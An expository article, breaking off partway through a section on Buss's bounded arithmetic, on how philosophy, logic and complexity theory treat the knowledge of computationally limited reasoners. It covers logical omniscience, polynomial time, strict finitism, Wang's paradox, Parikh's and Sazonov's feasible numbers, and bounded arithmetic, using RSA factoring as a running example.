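# What a Computationally Limited Reasoner Can Know: Feasibility-Based Accounts of Knowledge

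## The problem of logical omniscience and what "feasible" means

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Most formal theories of knowledge and rational belief include it, but no person or machine satisfies it. Someone can learn the axioms of arithmetic in an afternoon and never learn most of the theorems. Feasibility-based accounts instead hold that a reasoner knows, or ought to believe, only what it can work out with time and memory it could actually have. An answer within that limit is feasible. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists define the limit in very different ways. Some begin with numbers small enough to write out, or with weak theories of arithmetic. Others ask whether the reasoner has a fast method for a whole class of questions, how much work the evidence behind a claim to know would require, how far the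 reasoner can carry a chain of inference, or what probability it should give to a mathematical statement it has not proved.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

Logical omniscience follows from the definition of knowledge that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The definition uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent knows a statement exactly when it is true in every remaining world.

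The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who has sharp hearing but cannot see into a yard. The yard may contain a hen, which would cluck all the time, and may contain a dog, which would never bark, so there are four possible worlds. Zoe hears clucking, so she can discard the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

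The definition works well for this ordinary kind of ignorance, and researchers in security, distributed computing and game theory all use it. It causes problems for statements that logic alone settles. The tautology "there is a dog in the yard or there is not" is true in every world, including every world that Zoe cannot rule out, so by this definition she knows it. The same is true of a tautology ten thousand symbols long. Now suppose that an agent knows some statement A, and that A logically implies B. A is true in every world the agent cannot rule out, and B is true in every world where A is true, so the agent also knows B.

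This argument holds whether or not the agent has drawn the inference, and however long the derivation is. The agent's knowledge is deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything derivable from its members.

Logicians often derive the same result from two rules, which Halpern and Pucella state for the standard model in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Here K means "the agent knows that". The first rule allows the step from any valid statement A to KA. The second is an axiom: if KA and K(A implies B), then KB. When "A implies B" is valid, the first rule gives K(A implies B), and the axiom then turns KA into KB. Each rule seems to require little of a rational agent, and the axiom involves only one elementary inference. But Artemov and Kuznets (2014) point out in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* that even very complex inferences consist of simple steps. An agent that never fails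 to take the next easy step would therefore end up knowing even Fermat's Last Theorem.

Moving from knowledge to degrees of belief does not avoid the problem. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) points out that standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so the ideal Bayesian believer is certain of all of them. Hintikka saw the difficulty from the start, writing that a person who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the statements are complicated.

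Chess is a clear example. Its rules fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win. The answer is the same in every world where the rules are the same, so by the definition anyone who knows the rules knows the answer. In fact nobody knows it, because nobody has been able to do the computation required. Players can already see the whole board, so further observation would not help them.

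Artemov and Kuznets compare chess with tic-tac-toe. In theory the two games are similar, because the rules of each determine what perfect play achieves. In practice a child can memorise a strategy that never loses at tic-tac-toe, while a non-losing strategy for chess is out of reach for people and computers. Under Hintikka's definition, a player who knows the rules already knows both strategies. A theory that merely allowed agents to be ignorant of some consequences would accommodate the chess player's ignorance, but it would also have to count reasoning steps to explain why the two games differ.

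### What an answer costs

Computational complexity theory is the study of how many steps and how much memory a problem requires as its instances grow. The size of an instance is its input length, the number of symbols needed to write it down. For a number, this is the number of digits, not its value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, sixty binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A method that counts up to its input can therefore take too long to be useful even when the input fits on one line.

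A method runs in polynomial time when its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. With exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, each additional input symbol doubles the number of steps. The last column below assumes a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

| Input length n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
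| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

On inputs of length 10, the cubic and exponential methods take about the same time. At length 100, on a machine that runs a billion steps per second, the cubic method finishes in a thousandth of a second, while the exponential method would take about 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster would let the exponential method handle inputs only ten symbols longer in the same time.

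P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers one can check in polynomial time, given a proof. For example, checking a completed grid for a large Sudoku puzzle is quick, but finding one may take a long search. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one knows whether the two classes are the same, but nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they differ.

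Mathematical proof is a similar case. Kurt Gödel raised it in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses at length in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The question is whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system. Anyone who has a candidate proof can check it line by line in polynomial time. Anyone without one can try every string of n symbols, but there are at least 2ⁿ of those, and for n = 1,000 the search would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel noticed that nobody had ruled out a far better method. If P equals NP, such a method exists, and whoever had it could find any reasonably short proof in a reasonable time. So a limited reasoner that can recognise a proof may be unable to find it, though mathematicians have not proved that this gap is real.

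In 1965, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed that feasible computation is polynomial-time computation, a view now called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. One awkward consequence is that a method that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible.

### One number, three tasks

The later sections all use the same example. Someone secretly picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them, and publishes only the product N. A stranger who reads N can face three tasks.

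The easiest task is to check a proposed factorisation. If somebody provides p and q, the stranger multiplies them. For two 135-digit factors, the method taught in school takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and some additions. A computer does this at once, and a patient person could do it on paper.

Testing whether N is prime takes more ingenuity, but it is also feasible. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime, then raising any smaller positive number a to the power N − 1 and dividing by N leaves a remainder of 1. A single value of a that leaves any other remainder proves that N is not prime, and repeated squaring makes it possible to compute the remainder in polynomial time. Some composite numbers can pass this test, but in 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time method that is right for every N. Neither test needs to produce a factor, so the stranger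 can come to know that N has factors without knowing what they are.

Finding the factors is the hard task. Trial division of a 270-digit N means trying up to about 10¹³⁵ divisors. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, needs very roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps for a number with n digits. That is far fewer steps than trial division needs, but it still grows faster than any polynomial in n. When Aaronson wrote, this estimate rested on unproved conjectures. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Google Research published AI-generated papers that prove the sieve's running time without those conjectures. The papers do not make the sieve faster.

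Factoring also has a yes-or-no form: does N have a divisor between 2 and some bound y? This problem is in NP, because anyone given such a divisor can check it quickly. Anyone who could answer the question quickly could also find p quickly, by halving the range each time. No one has shown that a fast method is impossible.

RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, is a real example. The Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis found its two prime factors with the AI model Claude on September 19, 2026, and published them in *RSA-896* (2026). One factor ends in 919 and the other in 489, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A reader can check these digits by hand in a minute. Under the possible-worlds definition, everyone who understood multiplication knew both factors before that date, because the equation was already true in every world.

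For the running case, N should be larger, say 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed the challenge number of that length as unfactored on December 1, 2026, and estimated that it is about 35 billion times harder to factor with the sieve than RSA-896. Rumours of a fast factoring method had circulated the week before, but nobody had published one. The person who made N knows its factors and the stranger does not, although both can rule out exactly the same worlds on this point.

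### Three jobs an account may do

An account of limited knowledge may address what an agent knows, what the agent ought to believe, or what others may blame the agent for not knowing. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Hawke and his co-authors address only the descriptive question of what follows from the fact that somebody knows something. They explicitly set aside what an agent is obliged to know and what a computationally bounded agent can infer.

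What the stranger should believe is a separate question. If N ends in 1, the last digits of its smaller and larger factors must be 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. With no other information, a probability of about one quarter that the smaller factor ends in 7 seems sensible. But standard probability theory permits only 0 or 1, because arithmetic determines the answer.

Whether an agent is to blame for not knowing something depends partly on what the agent could have done. For example, an engineer might buy a number advertised as prime, install it in a security system without testing it, and later learn that it is composite. The engineer did not know that the number was composite or what its factors were, and a correct description of what the engineer knew does not show which kind of ignorance was a fault. Only the failure to know that the number was composite was a fault, because a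 quick test would have revealed it.

Hintikka first responded to the problem of logical omniscience by proposing to call a statement "indefensible" if it contradicts something that follows from what a person knows, even when the person cannot see the contradiction. Critics objected that the word sounds like a reproach, when the person's only shortcoming is limited capacity.

### Five tests of a workable standard

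A standard for limited reasoners could go wrong in several ways, and the following tests cover the main ones.

1. It gives definite verdicts. "Whatever the agent would see after reasonable reflection" does not, because reflection shades off gradually. Aaronson's example is the number 91: most people have met the fact that it is composite, and many need a moment to recover it. A usable standard has to place such cases on one side or the other.

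2. The agent can meet it. Logical omniscience fails here. So does any rule that costs more to apply than the original question cost to answer.

3. An agent that meets it still has ordinary competence. It is easy to avoid omniscience by treating knowledge as an arbitrary list of sentences, but then an agent may know that Jones and Smith are both late without knowing that Jones is late. Halpern and Pucella show that four well-known repairs, in their most general form, guarantee no law of knowledge whatever. This test pulls against the second one, since small competences add up to omniscience if nothing stops the chain.

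4. An outsider can check it. An auditor who wants to confirm that a machine has the factors of N can ask for them and multiply. Confirming that the machine could not have found them is much harder, because nobody has proved that factoring is infeasible.

5. It survives changes of wording and hardware. The verdict should not flip when someone asks for the prime factors of 1591 instead of asking whether 43 × 37 = 1591, a puzzle due to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Nor should it flip when the agent moves to a new computer. A limit of ten seconds fails on that count. Polynomial time does better, because reasonable designs of ordinary computer can imitate one another with only a polynomial loss of speed. Quantum computers may be an exception: Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on such a machine, but nobody has yet built one large enough to use it on N.

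## Strict finitism and feasible numbers

Strict finitism is the view that only numbers and proofs that can be constructed in practice are legitimate. It therefore limits the size of numbers and the length of computations, whereas polynomial time limits only how fast computing time may grow as questions get longer. Its supporters proposed it as a philosophy of mathematics, not a theory of knowledge, but it also offers an answer to the problem of logical omniscience. On this view, a derivation too long for anyone to carry out is not a proof, so nobody is at fault for not knowing its conclusion.

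### The case for an absolute limit

In a lecture published in 1935, the logician Paul Bernays compared 10 with 67 raised to the power 257⁷²⁹. As Carbone (1999) recounts in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, Bernays observed that mathematicians treat the two as the same kind of object, although arithmetical operations have no concrete meaning for numbers as large as the second. Anyone can draw ten strokes, but nobody could write out the larger number even in decimal, because its digit count is itself a number with 1,758 digits. Twenty years later, the mathematician David van Dantzig raised a similar doubt when he asked, in the title of an article, whether 10 to the power 10¹⁰ is a finite number.

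Bernays was criticizing intuitionism, the school that accepts a mathematical object only when someone can construct it, rather than recommending strict finitism. Haniková (2026), in *Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory as a framework for feasible numbers*, explains the worry that intuitionism looks unstable once "can construct" means in practice, not just in principle.

The Russian logician Alexander Yessenin-Volpin adopted the stricter reading. In a 1970 paper that Haniková quotes, he described the feasible numbers as those up to which it is possible to count. Zero is feasible. If n is feasible, then n is less than 10¹², so n + 1 is feasible too. But 10¹² is not feasible, and counting that far at one number per second would take about 32,000 years. Yessenin-Volpin saw no contradiction here, because he took feasibility to be an empirical notion, to which mathematical induction need not apply.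 Induction is the rule that whatever holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. He also denied that there is only one series of natural numbers, and held that 10¹² belonged to a longer series than the feasible numbers did.

The obvious challenge to strict finitism is to ask where the numbers stop. The logician Harvey Friedman raised it with Yessenin-Volpin during a lecture, and Hamkins (2025) quotes the exchange in *A potentialist conception of ultrafinitism*. Friedman asked whether 2¹ was real, then 2², then 2³, and so on towards 2¹⁰⁰. Yessenin-Volpin said yes every time, but each answer took longer than the last. Friedman realised that he would have to wait 2¹⁰⁰ times as long for a yes to 2¹⁰⁰ as he had for 2¹.

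The philosophical argument for the limit is about meaning. Platonists hold that a statement about numbers is true or false whether or not anyone could ever tell. Intuitionists object that people learn what mathematical statements mean by learning to recognise proofs of them, so they never acquire the idea of a truth beyond all proof. Dummett (1975) writes in *Wang's paradox* that the strict finitist uses an argument of the same form against the intuitionist. On this argument, people learn from constructions they can actually carry out, and nobody has learned anything from a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Mawby (2005) adds in *Strict Finitism as a Foundation for Mathematics* that it is odd to require numbers to be constructible in minds and then imagine minds powerful enough for whatever construction is needed. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who accepts the intuitionist's premise. Platonists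 reject that premise and can ignore the argument, as Mawby more or less concedes.

### Wang's paradox

Dummett sympathized with intuitionism but didn't want it to lead to strict finitism, so he tried to show that strict finitism contradicts itself. His argument, which he named after the logician Hao Wang, starts from the premises that zero is small and that if n is small then n + 1 is small, and concludes that every number is small. This is a version of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else.

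The trouble comes from collections that have no last member but are still bounded in size. Dummett's example, borrowed from Yessenin-Volpin, is the collection of heartbeats in someone's childhood. If the person was a child at one heartbeat, they were still a child at the next, so the collection has no last member. Dummett calls such a collection weakly infinite. It is also weakly finite, because for some number, such as 10¹², the collection has no member in that position.

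Strict finitists seem committed to a collection of this kind. Call a number n apodictic if there is an acceptable proof with at least n steps. Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, sets out Dummett's argument in roughly these steps:

1. If n is apodictic, so is n + 1, since anyone who can check n steps can check one more.
2. The number 10¹⁰⁰ is not apodictic, since nobody can check that many steps.
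3. Applying the first premise over and over, starting from 1, would lead to a contradiction. But it would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so the strict finitist does not count it as a proof. Induction would be quicker, but she rejects it, because in her view one cannot reach every number by counting.
4. Dummett therefore looks for a shorter route. Choose a number M that is not apodictic although M − 100 is, and call n "small" if n + 100 is apodictic.
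5. The number 1 is small, because 101 is apodictic. By the first premise, if n is small then n + 1 is small.
6. After about M − 100 steps it follows that M − 100 is small, which means that M is apodictic. That contradicts the choice of M. This time the strict finitist cannot complain about length, because M − 100 is apodictic.

Dummett concluded that no collection is both weakly finite and weakly infinite, and that strict finitism is "an untenable position". He attributed the problem to vague predicates in general, which he thought no consistent logic could govern.

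### Replies to Dummett

The philosopher Crispin Wright objected to this conclusion in 1982 because the same reasoning would also rule out "red" and "child", which people use confidently every day. Somebody who observed how they use these words would never have grounds to say that the words follow inconsistent rules. Haniková also credits Wright with a more technical objection. The definition of "weakly finite" mentions a finite number n, so anyone who uses it against a strict finitist already needs a notion of "finite" that the strict finitist accepts.

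The first of Magidor's two objections is that step 1 is false. Adding one grain to a scale never seems enough to tip it, yet some grain does. Similarly, reading speed and lifespan set a maximum number of steps that a person can check, even if no one can say what it is. Montesano Montessori (2019), in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, replies that Magidor has no justification for taking "can check in practice" to mean "can check before collapsing". Mathematicians normally stop long before they collapse, and a team working over several generations could check many more steps than any one of its members.

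This reply seems right for people, but Magidor is right about a computer with a fixed allowance of steps. If the program halts after exactly a million steps, it can complete a proof of a million steps but not one of a million and one, so the paradox does not arise.

Magidor's second objection concerns the choice of 100 in step 4. Dummett says that anyone who finds 100 too small may substitute a larger number k. But if k is too large to be apodictic, then 1 + k is not apodictic either, so 1 is not small and the argument has no starting point. Dummett needs two lengths that a person can check, k and M − k, whose sum M nobody can check, and she can think of no example.

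Strict finitists reject the following argument that some apodictic number has a double that is not apodictic. If we keep doubling an apodictic number, the result is no longer apodictic within a hundred doublings, so at some point a checkable length doubled into an uncheckable one. The argument assumes that every number on the way is either apodictic or not. Strict finitists, like intuitionists, do not grant this for a vague predicate, and they accept an existence claim only when somebody produces an example.

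Montesano Montessori judges that this second objection largely succeeds but leaves Dummett one small empirical opening. Researchers could find out how many steps mathematicians willingly check in a day, and how many make them collapse. If the second number were no more than twice the first, Dummett would have the k and M he needs, but Montesano Montessori does not expect this result.

Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, gives a mathematical model of the pattern that Dummett thought impossible. A nonstandard model of arithmetic satisfies the chosen axioms, but besides 0, 1, 2 and so on it contains extra elements larger than all of these. The ordinary numbers have no last member, yet they all lie below a single element. No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the ordinary numbers, so a reasoner cannot use induction to get from them to the extra ones. Dean uses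 such models of weak theories of arithmetic to interpret vague predicates. On this interpretation, classical logic still holds, a single step never changes whether the predicate applies, and the predicate has no sharp boundary.

This makes it hard to argue that the idea is incoherent. But the model's ceiling lies above every ordinary number, including 10¹², which patient counting would reach. Dean's semantics describes the structure of a vague limit but not where such a limit lies. Haniková tried another framework, Petr Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory, and found that it captures some but not all features of Yessenin-Volpin's feasible numbers.

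### A theory whose contradictions are too long to write

Rohit Parikh, a logician, found a different way out in 1971. He accepted that a theory of feasible numbers is inconsistent, and proved that the inconsistency does no harm in practice. He began with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and added a predicate F, for "feasible", with these rules:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
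- If x and y are feasible, so are x + y and x × y.
- Every number below a feasible number is feasible.
- One particular enormous number, θ, is not feasible.

Induction does not apply to statements that contain F. If it did, the first two rules would make every number feasible at once.

The rules contradict one another, since adding 1 to 0 often enough eventually reaches θ. Parikh's theorem concerns how long it takes to say so. Sazonov (1995), in *On Feasible Numbers*, describes a version in which θ is a tower of 2s, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels. Any proof of a contradiction then needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, and there are fewer electrons than that in the universe. Shorter proofs are safe in a stronger sense too. As Carbone explains, if a sufficiently short proof ends in a statement of ordinary arithmetic, without F, that statement is true. (The same paper by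 Parikh also contains a bounded theory of arithmetic, from which a separate line of research grew.)

If beliefs are deductively closed, anyone who accepts Parikh's rules believes every statement, including 0 = 1. But a reasoner who can only write proofs of realistic length will never derive 0 = 1 or any other false equation from them. So requiring a limited reasoner's beliefs to be consistent may be too strong, and it could be enough to require that the reasoner be unable to derive a contradiction in a proof of realistic length.

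A strict finitist cannot use this result without further argument, because Parikh proved it with ordinary mathematics, including the huge numbers she doubts. She could insist that only feasible proofs count in reasoning about the theory. Hamkins finds that circular, since one would need to know what "feasible" means before writing down the theory that was supposed to explain it. He grants that the same objection applies to classical logicians, who assume a good deal of arithmetic, such as the existence of formulas with 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, before they write down any axioms for arithmetic. He calls the dispute a standstill.

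### How lemmas shorten proofs

Parikh's ceiling is far too high for a theory of what people can count to. It is this high because very large numbers can be proved feasible in short proofs, even with only the first two rules, that 0 is feasible and that adding 1 preserves feasibility.

Proving that n is feasible one step at a time takes n steps, but a lemma shortens the proof. Call x a safe jump if adding x to any feasible number gives a feasible number. By the second rule, 1 is a safe jump. If x is a safe jump, then so is 2x, because one can jump twice. Applying this lemma a hundred times shows that 2¹⁰⁰ is a safe jump, and jumping from 0 shows that 2¹⁰⁰ is feasible. Single steps would have taken about 10³⁰ lines. In general, the doubling lemma reduces the number of steps from n to about the logarithm of n.

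The next step applies the trick to the exponents. A number x has level 1 if 2ˣ is a safe jump. Then 0 has level 1, because 2⁰ = 1. If x has level 1, so does x + 1, because doubling a safe jump gives another one. The level-1 numbers therefore obey the same two rules as the feasible numbers, and the argument works again with "level 1" in place of "feasible". A number x has level 2 if adding 2ˣ to any level-1 number gives a level-1 number. The level-2 numbers obey the two rules as well. We can continue for as many levels as we like, and the proof for each level takes the same few lines.

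The argument starts at the highest level and works down. With six levels, 0 has level 6, so 2⁰ = 1 has level 5. Then 2¹ = 2 has level 4, 2² = 4 has level 3, 2⁴ = 16 has level 2, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 has level 1. So 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, is feasible.

| Number to prove feasible | Single steps | Uses of the doubling lemma | Levels of nested lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 16 | 5 |
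| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 65,536 | 6 |

Each extra level adds another 2 to the tower, so about a thousand levels are enough for a tower of a thousand 2s. Sazonov (2013) notes in *Ultrafinitism* that a ceiling at that height already produces a contradiction that people could actually derive, so Parikh had to put θ far above that height.

The saving depends on abbreviations. The definition of each level uses the level below it twice, so the length doubles at each level if the definitions are written out in full. By Sazonov's count, the thousandth definition would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols.

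Carbone works out a similar case with multiplication. A 27-line proof shows that 65,536 is feasible, a 37-line proof does the same for 2²⁵⁶, and a 47-line proof for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each uses the multiplication rule only once. Carbone traces how each occurrence of a formula feeds into later ones, and proves that the traces must form loops in very short proofs of this kind, as the proof returns to the same lemma with larger and larger numbers. Unwinding the loops makes the proof exponentially longer.

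A limit on proof length therefore puts no comparable limit on the size of what can be proved. Two reasoners with the same time and memory may differ enormously in what they can work out if only one of them has found a useful lemma.

### Sazonov's lower ceiling

Sazonov wanted an upper bound that fits the intuition better. His feasible numbers contain 0, are closed under adding 1 and under addition, and stay below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. He had to give up closure under multiplication, because multiplying a thousand 2s together gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰. He also had to change the rules of proof, because nested lemmas would immediately yield feasible numbers past this low bound.

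Sazonov allows only normal proofs. Roughly, these are proofs without detours, in which a reasoner must work out each case from the axioms instead of proving a general statement and then applying it. He also requires every numerical expression in the proof to be short enough to write down. Under these restrictions, any derivation of a contradiction in his theory contains an expression with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols.

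Sazonov calls a number "middle" if it is at most the logarithm of some feasible number. In his theory, one can prove that 0 is a middle number, that 1,024 is not, and that x + 1 is a middle number whenever x is. In ordinary logic, these three statements lead to a contradiction in about a thousand steps. *primer on vagueness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, estimates that the full derivation would take about a million symbols, which anyone with a computer could produce. Sazonov's rules forbid this derivation because each of the thousand steps would apply the third statement as a lemma. He doubts that anyone will ever give a normal proof that even 50 is a middle number.

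One can also prove the negation of the third statement. Sazonov accepts this because he considers a theory contradictory only if every statement is provable in it, and not every statement is provable in this one.

The restriction does poorly on the tests for a workable standard, because someone who has proved A and proved that A implies B may still have no right to conclude B, and so loses a good part of ordinary competence. The theory is also sensitive to the choice of symbols. Sazonov shows that adding a symbol for "twice x" makes it inconsistent in practice, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ then has a name of about a thousand symbols. He presents the restriction as a first experiment and sketches a more liberal version that bans only detours that give short names to long expressions.

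Sazonov's approach has an advantage over polynomial time because an absolute limit can apply to a single problem of fixed size. Consider a variant of chess in which each player makes two moves in a row and the game has at most a hundred moves. White has a strategy that never loses. Otherwise Black could force a win, but White could move a knight out and back, which hands Black the opening position with the roles reversed. The proof is short, but nobody can extract the strategy from it. Polynomial time can't describe this difficulty, because it concerns how computation time grows on larger and larger boards, and people care about chess on the standard board.

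### Where to put the ceiling

Yessenin-Volpin chose 10¹² as the bound on feasible numbers, and Sazonov chose 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹. *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (Kornai, 2025) tries to derive a bound from the limits of a reasoner. It models the reasoner as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and restricts its processing speed, bandwidth and memory. The model is meant for quick, intuitive thinking, such as understanding a sentence, not for long chains of deduction. It gives a lower bound of 10²⁰ and an upper bound of 10⁴⁰ for the size of the mathematical universe.

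*A Finitist's Manifesto* (2020) describes an earlier attempt by Kornai that started from the physical world and imagined a universe that could store 2⁵¹² bytes, or about 10¹⁵⁵ bits. One estimate puts the computational capacity of the actual universe lower, at 10¹²⁰ bits. Deriving the limit from the reasoner suits a theory of knowledge better, but the two bounds this gives still differ by a factor of 10²⁰. They don't settle whether a number between them, such as 2¹⁰⁰, is feasible.

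Hamkins argues that any sharp cutoff is arbitrary, and supports this with a construction. Suppose that numbers stop at 100. Then 10 is the largest number whose square exists, so a reasoner can treat the numbers below 10 as digits and write strings of five of them. Those strings behave like the numbers up to 99,999, and the reasoner can define addition and multiplication for them without mentioning a number above 100. The same method works for any largest number of reasonable size, so someone who can handle the numbers below it and make short lists of them can already calculate well beyond it.

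### The number N and the duty to believe

The 2,048-bit number N from the running example is larger than 2²⁰⁴⁷, and its two secret primes have about 308 digits each, so all three numbers exceed every ceiling proposed by Yessenin-Volpin, Sazonov and Kornai. A strict finitist who accepts only numbers that one could reach stroke by stroke must say that N is not feasible and that nobody can know its factors, not even the person who multiplied them. Yet that person can demonstrate the knowledge to anyone by showing the two primes. Sazonov's reply is that a short string of digits may be feasible without denoting a feasible number. But then the interesting knowledge is about strings of digits, and the ceiling on numbers does not determine which facts about strings are within reach.

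A limit on the number of steps separates the three tasks better. Multiplying the two primes by the school method takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, or a little over a day of uninterrupted work at one per second. The Fermat test for primality needs some 2,000 squarings of numbers with up to 617 digits, which comes to close to 800 million single-digit multiplications. These would take about 25 years by hand but less than a second on a machine that does a billion a second. Trial division could take 10³⁰⁸ steps, which is beyond any person or machine. The limit therefore allows the multiplication and rules out trial division, but whether it allows the Fermat test depends on whether the reasoner has a computer.

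Such a limit can excuse people from a duty to know something, but it does not oblige them to know everything within it. If the stranger has no method that finds the factors within any number of steps available to people, nobody can reasonably demand that the stranger know them. The engineer who installed an untested composite number has no such excuse, since the test falls well within the limit. However, the stranger could multiply 95,000 pairs of digits tomorrow and has no reason to, and a reasoner who tried to settle every question within reach would never finish. The limit also does not help the stranger decide how confident to be that the smaller factor ends in 7.

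The nested lemmas make even the excuse uncertain. The stranger's ignorance is excusable only if no short route to the factors is available, and counting the steps of the long route does not show that. The excuse depends on how much computation is required by the best method that the reasoner has or could be expected to find. That amount depends on the size of the input, which is one reason *Feasible constructivism* (Gorbow and Linnebo, 2026) replaces the fixed ceiling with a limit that grows polynomially with that size.

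## Bounded arithmetic and polynomial-time reasoning

Bounded arithmetic is a family of weak theories of the whole numbers whose proofs use only concepts of limited computational complexity. These theories provide the mathematics for describing a reasoner whose computational limit grows with the size of the input. Unlike strict finitism, they place no upper bound on the numbers. Every number has a successor, and any two numbers have a sum and a product. The theories restrict induction instead, and this restriction determines which functions a reasoner can learn to compute from a proof.

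### From bounded formulas to polynomial time

Parikh introduced the first such theory in the 1971 paper that also set out his inconsistent theory of feasible numbers. He kept the usual axioms for addition and multiplication but allowed induction only for formulas in which every quantifier is bounded. A quantifier is a phrase such as "for every y" or "there is a y", and it is bounded if it has an upper limit, as in "there is a y below x". *Meta-Mathematics of Computational Complexity Theory* (Oliveira, 2025) traces the whole field to Parikh's theory.

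The restriction keeps numbers from growing too fast. Parikh showed that if the theory proves that for every x there is a y in some bounded relation to x, then some such y is no larger than a fixed polynomial in x, such as x³ + 5. That y has only a few times as many digits as x. Since 2ˣ outgrows every polynomial, the theory cannot prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. For the 2,048-bit number N of the running example, 2ᴺ would have more than 2²⁰⁴⁷ binary digits.

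Parikh's theory still does not match polynomial time. Nobody knows a fast way to check certain bounded formulas, such as "N has a divisor between 2 and y". Some fast computations also produce outputs larger than the theory's polynomial bounds allow. Given an n-digit input x, a method that runs for n² steps can print n² digits, while a polynomial in x has only a fixed multiple of n digits.

Alan Cobham had described the polynomial-time functions in 1965 without mentioning a machine. He started from a few simple functions, such as doubling a number or halving it and dropping the remainder, and gave two rules for making new ones. The first rule, composition, feeds the output of one function into another. The second is limited recursion on notation. Given functions g, h and k, it defines a function f by

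- start: f(a, 0) = g(a)
- step: f(a, b) = h(a, b, f(a, ⌊b/2⌋)) for b above 0

provided that f(a, b) never exceeds k(a, b). Here ⌊b/2⌋ is b without its last binary digit, so the recursion for a 2,048-digit b takes 2,048 rounds, not b rounds.

The proviso excludes functions that grow too fast. For example, let f(0) = 2, and for y > 0 let f(y) be the square of f(⌊y/2⌋). After 40 rounds the value is 2 to the power 2⁴⁰, which has about a trillion binary digits. No k built by the same rules grows that fast, so they do not allow this definition. Cobham proved that his rules produce exactly the functions that a machine can compute in polynomial time.

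In Oliveira's version of the scheme, the fastest-growing starting function is the smash function:

x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|)

Here |x| is the number of binary digits in x, which equals log₂(x + 1) rounded up. For example, |5| = 3, because 5 in binary is 101. In binary, x # y is a 1 followed by |x|·|y| zeros, so if x has n digits, x # x has n² + 1. Applying # repeatedly gives numbers whose length is any chosen power of n. N # N has 4,194,305 binary digits, or about half a megabyte.

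In 1975 the computer scientist Stephen Cook turned Cobham's scheme into a theory called PV, for "polynomially verifiable". It consists of equations and has a name for every function that the rules produce. A recursion is legitimate only if its bound holds, which may not be obvious, so Cook allowed a recursive function into the theory only after a proof about earlier functions had established the bound.

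PV's main rule of proof is induction on binary notation. Li (2025), in *An Introduction to Feasible Mathematics and Bounded Arithmetic for Computer Scientists*, illustrates it with a function that satisfies f(0) = 0, f(2n) = f(n) + 2n and f(2n + 1) = f(n) + 2n + 1. For example, f(13) = 13 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 23. The rule can be used to prove that f(x) is never more than 2x. This holds for 0. If it holds for n, then f(2n) is at most 2n + 2n, which is twice 2n, and f(2n + 1) is at most 4n + 1, which is less than twice 2n + 1. Every positive number is either 2n or 2n + 1 for some smaller n, so the bound holds for all numbers. Getting from 0 to a number with 2,048 binary digits takes 2,048 steps this way, while ordinary induction, from n to n + 1, would take at least 2²⁰⁴⁷.

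Yet PV also has ordinary induction for any property that can be checked quickly, and Li explains why. Suppose that 0 has the property and some larger n lacks it. Ordinary induction then amounts to the claim that some m below n has the property while m + 1 lacks it. Binary search finds such an m by testing the midpoint, keeping the half in which only the lower end has the property, and repeating. For a 2,048-digit n this takes about 2,048 tests.

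### Buss's theory and the witnessing theorem

Samuel Buss went a little further in his 1985 doctoral thesis, which he published the next year as *Bounded Arithmetic* (Buss 1986). He introduced a series of theories, of which S¹₂ is the one for polynomial time. S¹₂ has quantifiers, the smash function, and induction on notation for NP properties. An NP property has the form "there is a y, not much longer than x, that passes a quick check". One example is having a divisor other than 1 and the number itself.

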